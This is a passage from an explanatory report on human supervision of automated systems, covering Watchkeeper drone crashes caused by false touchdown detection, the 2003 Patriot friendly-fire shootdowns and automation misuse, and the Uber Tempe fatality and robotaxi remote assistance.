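| 1.5 s | About 23 ft | The tail moves to push the nose down |
| 0 s | 0 ft | The aircraft hits the runway, nose down at 35 degrees |

The computer had registered a landing because of the altimeters, and it did not recheck this after rejecting them. Nobody was hurt, but WK006 was beyond economical repair. The fog was so thick that the ground crew couldn't tell the fire service where the aircraft had come down.

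### A minute in which to abort

Once the tail moved, the crew had about a second and a half, too little time to notice the dive and respond. But the computer had wrongly recorded a landing 57 seconds earlier. The abort key still worked with the master override on, and any abort reset the computer's record to show that the aircraft was in the air. The crew could have saved the aircraft by pressing the key at almost any point in that minute.

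They had no obvious reason to press it. The timeout message appeared a third time, but they had selected the master override to stop the timeout from ending the landing, and the aircraft seemed to be descending normally. To recognise the danger, they would have had to know that the message concerned touchdown detection and that a false touchdown would cause a dive near the runway. A message that the altimeters were reading less than a metre at 360 feet would have been much easier to interpret. Some of the aircraft's other messages were more misleading. If a crew had set the aircraft to ignore a particular cause of aborts and that cause then arose, the screen showed a message that the landing had been aborted while the aircraft was still landing.

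The inquiry panel named three direct causes: the use of laser height at the connect point, cloud at that point, and flawed software logic. Selecting the master override was one of 11 contributory factors. The panel thought the crew had selected it too early. The remaining fuel supports this view, since the aircraft had taken off with enough for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. The captain had felt pressure to land within a half-hour slot, although no other flights were due and the airfield would probably have extended it. The crew also believed that air traffic controllers were becoming agitated, but the panel found no sign of this on the recordings.

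Waiting alone might not have been enough. An hour after the crash, the cloud had lifted only to about 200 feet, still below the connect point, and night was falling. A better reason to wait was to ask for advice. The crews of Reaper, a larger drone flown by the Royal Air Force, routinely consulted their chain of command and the manufacturer before an unusual action. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own Watchkeeper flights in West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army crews at Boscombe Down or the ministry's airworthiness authority. If the crew had called the company, they might have learned of the restriction.

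### What the Army and the ministry didn't know

The people around the crew were poorly placed to correct them. The authorising officer, a civilian contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper, had no training for that role and didn't put on a headset, so could not fully discuss the problem. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the problem only when the aircraft crashed. No commissioned officer in the brigade was qualified on it either. Air Marshal Richard Garwood, the director general of the Defence Safety Authority (2016), wrote that the programme suffered from "a lack of air or aviation mindedness at every turn".

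The reference cards and the technical manual also gave different procedures for landing in low cloud, and neither explained the landing logic well enough for a crew to work out what an override would do. The panel had to ask for a description of that logic. Elbit owned the document, and the panel could read it only under the supervision of Thales and UAV Tactical Systems. Garwood admitted that even after a long inquiry, the panel did not understand the software well enough to tell whether other conditions could cause the same crash.

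A crew is poorly placed to command such an aircraft because they must decide when to override the computer, yet neither they nor their superiors can predict the result. Better training would have helped only if the instructors had known that an aircraft in fog might register a landing at the connect point.

Two more Watchkeepers fell into Cardigan Bay in early 2017. The panel investigating the loss of WK042 in February had to examine whether the aircraft's documents gave crews enough information for emergencies, a weakness that the WK006 inquiry had already found. WK043 crashed in March, 20 minutes into a training flight. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* describes Army pilots under Thales instruction who saw the engine speed fluctuate, received a series of error messages and sent the aircraft out to sea to follow emergency procedures.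 Investigators blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) was specifically required to cover how crews at West Wales Airport learned to fly the aircraft.

### WK050: a real landing that the computer missed

On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down at West Wales Airport, farther along the runway than planned. This time the computer failed to register the landing. Forces News reports that the computer aborted the landing near the end of the runway, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was 12 metres (about 40 feet) above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. Nobody was hurt, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*.

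The take-off was consistent with the landing logic described in the WK006 inquiry. Once the computer had registered a landing and the aircraft was rolling freely, the aircraft would stay on the runway until a cable caught it. Before that point, any abort would make it take off and go around. WK050's computer had not registered a landing, so it followed the procedure for an aircraft still in the air.

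The go-around began with an error, but by the time the pilot acted, continuing it was probably the safest option. The aircraft had power, was climbing and would normally have flown to a go-around point, from which the crew could have tried to land again. If the pilot had done nothing, the aircraft would probably have survived. With no engine power at 12 metres, it had to come down almost at once, beyond the end of the runway.

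The pilot's decision is still easy to understand. The aircraft had just landed and was taking off again without an order, towards a road and houses. If it had been out of control, cutting the engine might have kept it from going farther. The pilot had a few seconds at most to work out whether it was.

### Neither "trust it" nor "take over"

In the crashes of WK031 and WK006, the crews switched off protections that might have saved the aircraft, then let it continue. In the crash of WK050, the pilot stopped a manoeuvre that would probably have saved it. The crashes involved different people, two of them former military pilots, so it is hard to blame the pattern on one careless crew.

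Telling crews to always trust the computer would not have solved the problem. The computer was wrong about the ground in all three cases, and WK006 might have kept aborting its landings in the fog until it ran low on fuel. Telling crews to take over when something looks wrong would be worse, because they could stop a landing, stop the engine or stop the computer from aborting, but they couldn't level the wings and land the aircraft themselves.

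A more useful guide is how easily the crew can undo each action. Holding in the air or going around uses fuel but leaves most other choices open. Cutting the engine at 12 metres can't be undone. Using the master override falls in between, since the crew can still abort, but only if they realise in time that they need to. On this view, the WK006 crew should have held and asked for help, and the WK050 pilot should have let the aircraft climb before deciding anything.

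The guide has exceptions. With a storm approaching, the WK031 crew could not wait as long as the WK006 crew. An aircraft short of fuel eventually has to land, and Garwood accepted the master override as a reasonable last resort in that case. An uncontrolled climb towards a town may also justify cutting the engine. A pilot can't weigh all this in two seconds. Watchkeeper crews needed to know which emergency they were in, as well as having the well-practised emergency actions that Bainbridge recommended.

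### The remedies and their limits

The ministry had a chance to prevent the WK006 crash. In February 2015, after the loss of WK031, it received formal safety advice about the landing software. Its project team treated the advice as a capability issue rather than a safety issue, because a Watchkeeper that repeated the accident would probably crash on the runway, away from people. The team also thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. It had considered only that a gust could trigger a false touchdown, and missed the possibility that an ordinary descent through fog could do the same.

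Thales suggested several changes, including different altimeters, a physical sensor to detect weight on the wheels, and removing or changing touchdown detection when a crew selected the master override. None was simple, and the work stalled while the project team waited for the inquiry into WK031 and Thales waited for instructions from the project team. The Army resumed flying in March 2015. WK006 crashed that November, and the WK031 report came out in August 2016.

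The WK006 panel recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing or start its post-landing actions in the air. It also called for a review of every condition that could cause a false touchdown, and for a complete description of the flight software that crews could use in an emergency. The panel recommended setting tested weather limits, removing the "all-weather" label, and creating a proper manual and training for authorising officers. It suggested a deadline for replying to safety advice so that such advice would not be ignored again.

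The software change was necessary but difficult to get right. In the illustrative figures above, a real landing and a dip in flight both score 8. Raising the threshold from 7 to 10 would prevent the false touchdown, but the computer would also miss the real one, and the aircraft might take off again. The loss of WK050 showed that a missed touchdown is dangerous too, whether or not a change of this kind contributed to it. Comparing the laser readings with GPS height would have caught the error in fog at 360 feet without making real landings harder to detect. It would have helped less with WK031, which was already close to the ground. A reliable wheel sensor would help in both cases because it detects contact directly, but it would have to survive rough airstrips.

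A new manual could describe only behaviour engineers already knew about, so the panel's proposed software review was at least as important.

The Royal Artillery temporarily moved its flying to Ascension Island in the Atlantic, while testing continued in Wales. Garwood was confident that engineers would fix the technical faults but expected the organisational ones to be harder. The aircraft lost in 2017 and 2018 suggest that fixing the original false touchdown fault was not enough to make Watchkeeper reliable. After the WK050 report, the ministry said it had acted on the issues. In November 2024, the government announced that it would retire the fleet by March 2025.

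## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: overreliance on an automatic weapon system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, trusted their computer too much and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Watchkeeper crews also misjudged their computer, but the aircraft they lost had nobody on board. A Patriot battery isn't an unmanned vehicle, but in one of its modes the crew supervise a machine that fires unless they stop it. The shootdowns are among the most thoroughly documented defence cases of such supervision.

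### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Two soldiers watch the results on screens in a truck-mounted compartment. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can still abort a missile in flight. The modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

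*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot. Crews could choose the mode and stop a launch, but in automatic mode they had few "decision leverage points", or places where they could influence the computer's reasoning as it prepared to fire.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies suggested that its logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous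 cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper urging caution about automatic mode but couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training. Hawley and colleagues later turned the paper into their air defence primer. A specialist on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns told Hawley that in the 1992 paper he had predicted everything that happened.

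Automatic firing was poorly suited to the 2003 war because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screens would have been friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the computer classified aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time would have trusted those symbols far too much.

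### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a battery crew who were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply. Its IFF equipment had probably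 lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown the failure. The battery crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in that mode.

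The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. A well-trained crew might have used a minute to ask the nearby battery about the track, but in ten seconds it could have done little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

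US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch, but listed eight contributory factors, including the broad missile criteria, the crew's training and return routes that planners had drawn without considering where the Patriots were. The board's finding is more useful because some aircraft in any large air campaign will have broken equipment, and the people on the ground need another way to recognise them.

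### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Patriot units had also been seeing false missile tracks on their screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Texas station CBS 11, describes the weeks its reporters spent with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, when such tracks appeared repeatedly. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks too, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

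After the loss of the Tornado, some units chose to leave their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that commanders could check again before anything fired.

| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if the operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless the operator halts it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk were flying near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted.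 Each report made the operators more confident that the threat was real.

The second report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The political scientist Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Two observers who make independent mistakes 1% of the time will both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, but if the same interference misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence.

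The tactical director at the battalion's command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared in case the battalion had to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the order would only have prepared them, and an operator would still have had to authorise a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

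This was a mode error, and keeping the launchers on standby made it easier to commit. They couldn't fire in either mode while on standby, so a battery in automatic mode seemed as safe as one in semi-automatic. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. Standby was the only barrier to firing, and the order removed it. Riggs's sources said the crew could have called up the target's speed, which would have helped them tell a jet from a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check.

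Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's version in stating that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the battery did what the centre intended and there was no mode error. Riggs's sources support Hawley's version, describing an order to bring the launchers up that led to an automated launch. The summary may have called this an order to launch because a launch was the result. The battalion's data recorders weren't working, so investigators couldn't check these accounts against an electronic record of the engagement.

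Hawley also doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. On this account, they fired at a missile that did not exist, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, it found the F/A-18.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery's system reclassified White's lead aircraft from an unknown object to an enemy missile. Riggs's sources said the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the computer and held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

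### Counting the launches

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which puts the friendly-fire share at 18%. Ding puts it at 25%, based on three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. The Defense Science Board lists the same three incidents but says Patriot fired in only two. Hawley's figure is therefore the better measure of how often a launch was a mistake.

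None of these figures is a count of missiles fired, since a battery may fire more than one at a target. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Central Command had not announced how many were fired. It also reported that Patriot units did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land. According to the Arms Control Association, an Army command's own history claimed nine interceptions out of nine. The Defense Science Board rated eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

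### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence chief, asked the laboratory to find out how Patriot units had got into this position. In an email, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) summarises the team's report, which had two main themes.

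*Undisciplined automation* means automating functions without enough regard for how this affects the people who must work with the system. Patriot's developers automated what they could and expected operators to handle the rest. Hawley found that they had paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how the Army should train people for them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers didn't fully correct this in later software, and the Army didn't teach crews about it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

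The laboratory calls the crews' overreliance *automation misuse*. The crews accepted the computer's classifications without enough scrutiny, a bias researchers had already demonstrated in other settings. Hawley blames much of this on the Army, which trained crews largely through routine drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Patriot's culture rewarded quick firing and unquestioning trust. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

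Undisciplined automation helps explain the misuse. A crew has no particular reason to doubt the computer if nobody tells them it can mistake a jet for a missile. The nine real missiles also gave the Patriot crews good reasons to act fast. Intelligence briefings had warned of chemical warheads, and in 1991 a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A crew that hesitated over every symbol might have let another missile through.

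### Training for a computer that can be wrong

The laboratory recommended giving operators effective control over firing and raising their level of expertise. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) set out two stages of training. Crews would first learn to run the system well when it worked properly, with qualified instructors, clear standards and feedback after each exercise. They would then practise situations the drills didn't cover, including ones in which the automation was unreliable. The Defense Science Board also wanted exercises to include confusing situations and surprises.

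The laboratory and the Army's air defence school tried a version of this training with soldiers from an active Patriot unit, with good results. It used deliberate practice, which is repeated work on specific weaknesses with expert feedback. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. The Army's personnel system would have limited the benefits of even good training, because Patriot operators need several years of full-time work to become competent and the Army often reassigned them sooner.

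A major software update did not solve the problem either. When the Army tested it in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. By 2017, crews were training on similar incidents and learning how to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported that the courses were not much longer. When tests departed from the script, crews still made the same mistakes as before.

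### Should the tactical director have answered for it?

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. It found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the signs were beforehand. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

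The board had a point, because a person who directs lethal weapons ought to know what an order will do. The officers farther south also showed that it was possible to doubt the screen and hold fire. But they had more time, and the board's criticism was about the moments after launch. The radar showed the target destroyed within seconds. In that time, the director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, reject a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order through. A reprimand might have made the next director more careful, but it wouldn't have made the firing mode easier to see. Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone.

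### Ding's account: the software came first

The two dominant theories of military accidents concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. *Normal accidents* theory holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Research on *high reliability organisations* holds that a strong safety culture and experienced operators can prevent most failures. Ding argues that these explanations start too late, and looks instead at how the military bought and developed the system's software.

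The US military has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers set the requirements, then design, build and test the software before handing it over. Operators have little influence until the testing stage, when major changes are expensive. Ding thinks this causes accidents because developers produce confusing controls, miss dangers that users would have noticed, and leave known faults in place once it is too late to fix them. Hawley recalled that the Army, having already paid for one early Patriot interface, used it even though it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change its settings.

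Much of the Patriot evidence fits Ding's argument. Training exercises had shown for years that the encrypted IFF system performed poorly, and testers knew that the computer might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding concedes that the false track in the F/A-18 case looks more like a normal accident, because developers would have struggled to foresee the interaction between radars that produced it.

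Like Ding, Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and criticises the waterfall process. Ding accepts that operators made errors. The two disagree more about what better operators could have achieved with the same software. Hawley considers expertise essential, while Ding doubts that experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

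### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Researchers could test this in a simulator, using some crews with ordinary training and others with the training Hawley wanted. Some crews from each group would use the 2003 software, and the rest would use a version that operators had helped to design. Every crew would face the same mix of real missiles, false tracks and friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment. If the crews with Hawley's training made far fewer mistakes than ordinary crews on the old software, that would support his emphasis on training. If they did no better, but both groups made fewer mistakes with the new software, that would support Ding. The researchers would also have to count the real missiles that each crew let through, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing.

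The war provides only weak evidence. The southern battery used the same kind of system and held fire, which suggests that people could catch the error if they had time. The battery that shot down White also held fire the next day, when the main change was probably how much its commanders trusted the computer. But 15 missiles at once are harder to believe than one, and both stories come from unnamed sources. The 2006 test is also inconclusive, because the crews were poorly trained and the new system still had technical problems, such as lost tracks.

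Development records would also test the prediction in Ding's theory that faults persist because the process makes late changes too difficult. If the records showed that engineers had an inexpensive fix for the IFF problem and the Army gave it low priority, the cause would be the Army's priorities more than the waterfall process. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the fault.

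Ding also describes a success, in which an Air Force software team that worked closely with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. This shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs, but it is weak evidence about weapons, whose crews may have only seconds to respond to a fault.

On the evidence so far, Ding's account fits the Tornado better. Narrower missile criteria might have prevented that launch without any change in the crew. Training and procedures matter more for the F/A-18, because a director who knew the firing mode would probably not have given the order that led to its loss. Even so, Patriot's design was also at fault, since units had resorted to launcher standby because they had no good way to keep automatic tracking while requiring consent to fire.

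### Who decides when a Patriot fires

Commanders set a battery's task and its rules for firing, and engineers set the criteria by which the computer identifies a threat. In automatic mode, the system can fire without the operator's approval. The operator can halt or abort an engagement, but only by acting in time. Because the crew sit near their weapon, their most important communications link is to headquarters. When that link was weak or broken in 2003, a battery could still fire in self-defence on its own authority.

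After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew that authority and required its own approval for every launch. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery can get an answer. The new rule was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came.

The Army later replaced launcher standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. This works better when many friendly aircraft are flying than during a mass missile attack. Hawley accepts that in such an attack, people may be too slow and the computer needs more autonomy.

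An operator's consent is a real check only if the operator thinks about the decision to fire. Hawley and colleagues reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions based on conscious judgement rather than on going along with the computer. US policy has long required positive human control of such weapons, but Hawley complains that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console.

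Two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

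## Robotaxis: the Tempe test driver and Waymo's remote agents

People supervise self-driving cars in two main ways. A test driver, or the owner of a car that steers itself under supervision, sits at the wheel, watches the road constantly and must take over if the software makes a mistake. Like the Patriot crews, the driver has to notice what the software has missed. The remote agent of a robotaxi, a taxi with an empty driver's seat, works in an office and responds when the car requests help, so the agent may never learn of a problem that the software doesn't detect.

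### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself around a test route with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

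| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an "unknown object", which the software expects to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
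| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
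| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would walk across, but only after consistently recognising one, and Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

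Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or too abruptly, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres during the wait. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

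An operator who heard nothing therefore couldn't tell a clear road from a hazard that the software was still checking, even though Uber was relying on the operator most during those checks.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

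### One operator and an unwatched camera

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That is enough time for someone watching the road with their hands just above the wheel, as Uber required. But the operator was streaming a video on a phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. They looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap of the same road, they looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

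The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because of distraction by the phone. It also named three contributing failures at Uber, which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs probably affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

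About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, so the company gave that job to the person at the wheel as well. That person now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and there was no second operator to notice if they used a phone. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had no safety division, and its safety manager was also its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

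The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Streaming a video was a deliberate breach of the rules and went well beyond the fading attention that Bainbridge described. But the NTSB stressed that people get worse at noticing automation's failures as those failures become rarer. Even without a phone, an operator might have been looking elsewhere after an hour of uneventful driving. Uber had chosen to rely on the operator's attention despite this well-known weakness, and had then removed the colleague who could have compensated for it.

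In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures make a long lapse in attention much easier to notice, without making the task of watching any easier.

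### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Millions of ordinary drivers now do a version of the Tempe operator's job. On the car industry's scale, a Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it continuously. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, but Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that owners are legally and morally responsible for such a car without the training, information or clearly defined role they would need to supervise it well.

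In a 2023 study, Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems. Some knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel. Others used the system in unsafe conditions because they misunderstood its limits. The interviews show how misuse happens, but not how common it is.

In another study they cite, 26 professional safety drivers did almost the opposite. These drivers learned where the software was weak, took over early and passed tips to one another. This probably prevents crashes, but it can also hide faults from the manufacturer. If a driver always brakes before a difficult junction, nobody finds out what the software would have done there.

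Crash statistics for these cars are hard to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues mention an analysis in which Tesla had the highest fatal crash rate of any brand in the United States, at 5.6 per billion miles for models from 2018 to 2022. That rate includes crashes in which the software wasn't driving, and it may partly reflect who buys Teslas and how they drive. Mukherjee and colleagues also mention a driver who had a heart attack and used Full Self-Driving to travel the 13 miles to an emergency room. The system may have saved the driver's life, though the driver was in no condition to supervise it.

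In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash much like the one in Tempe. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family over the Tempe crash and faced no comparable finding at trial.

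Two months later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas. It had received reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. In each case, a driver was supposed to be supervising. Some may have been inattentive. Others may have been watching, but the car seemed about to stop and they realised it wouldn't only when it was in the junction.

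### How a driverless car asks for help

A robotaxi's remote agent doesn't have to watch the road all day. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies' answers to a Senate inquiry, agents generally don't steer, brake or accelerate either. They provide remote assistance, which works roughly as follows:

1. The car meets a situation that it can't get through or isn't sure how to handle, such as a blocked lane. It sends a question, and may stop while it waits.
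2. An agent looks at the scene. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, explained in 2024 that its agents see live pictures from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional display of what the software has detected. They can also replay the last few moments.
3. The agent answers the question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path.
4. The software takes the answer into account and decides what to do. It may reject the advice.

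A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows that a remote agent is better suited to handling the aftermath of a sudden collision than to preventing it. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped cars, in front of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. Waymo said that the car braked to below 6 mph before it hit her. No agent could have responded in time. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

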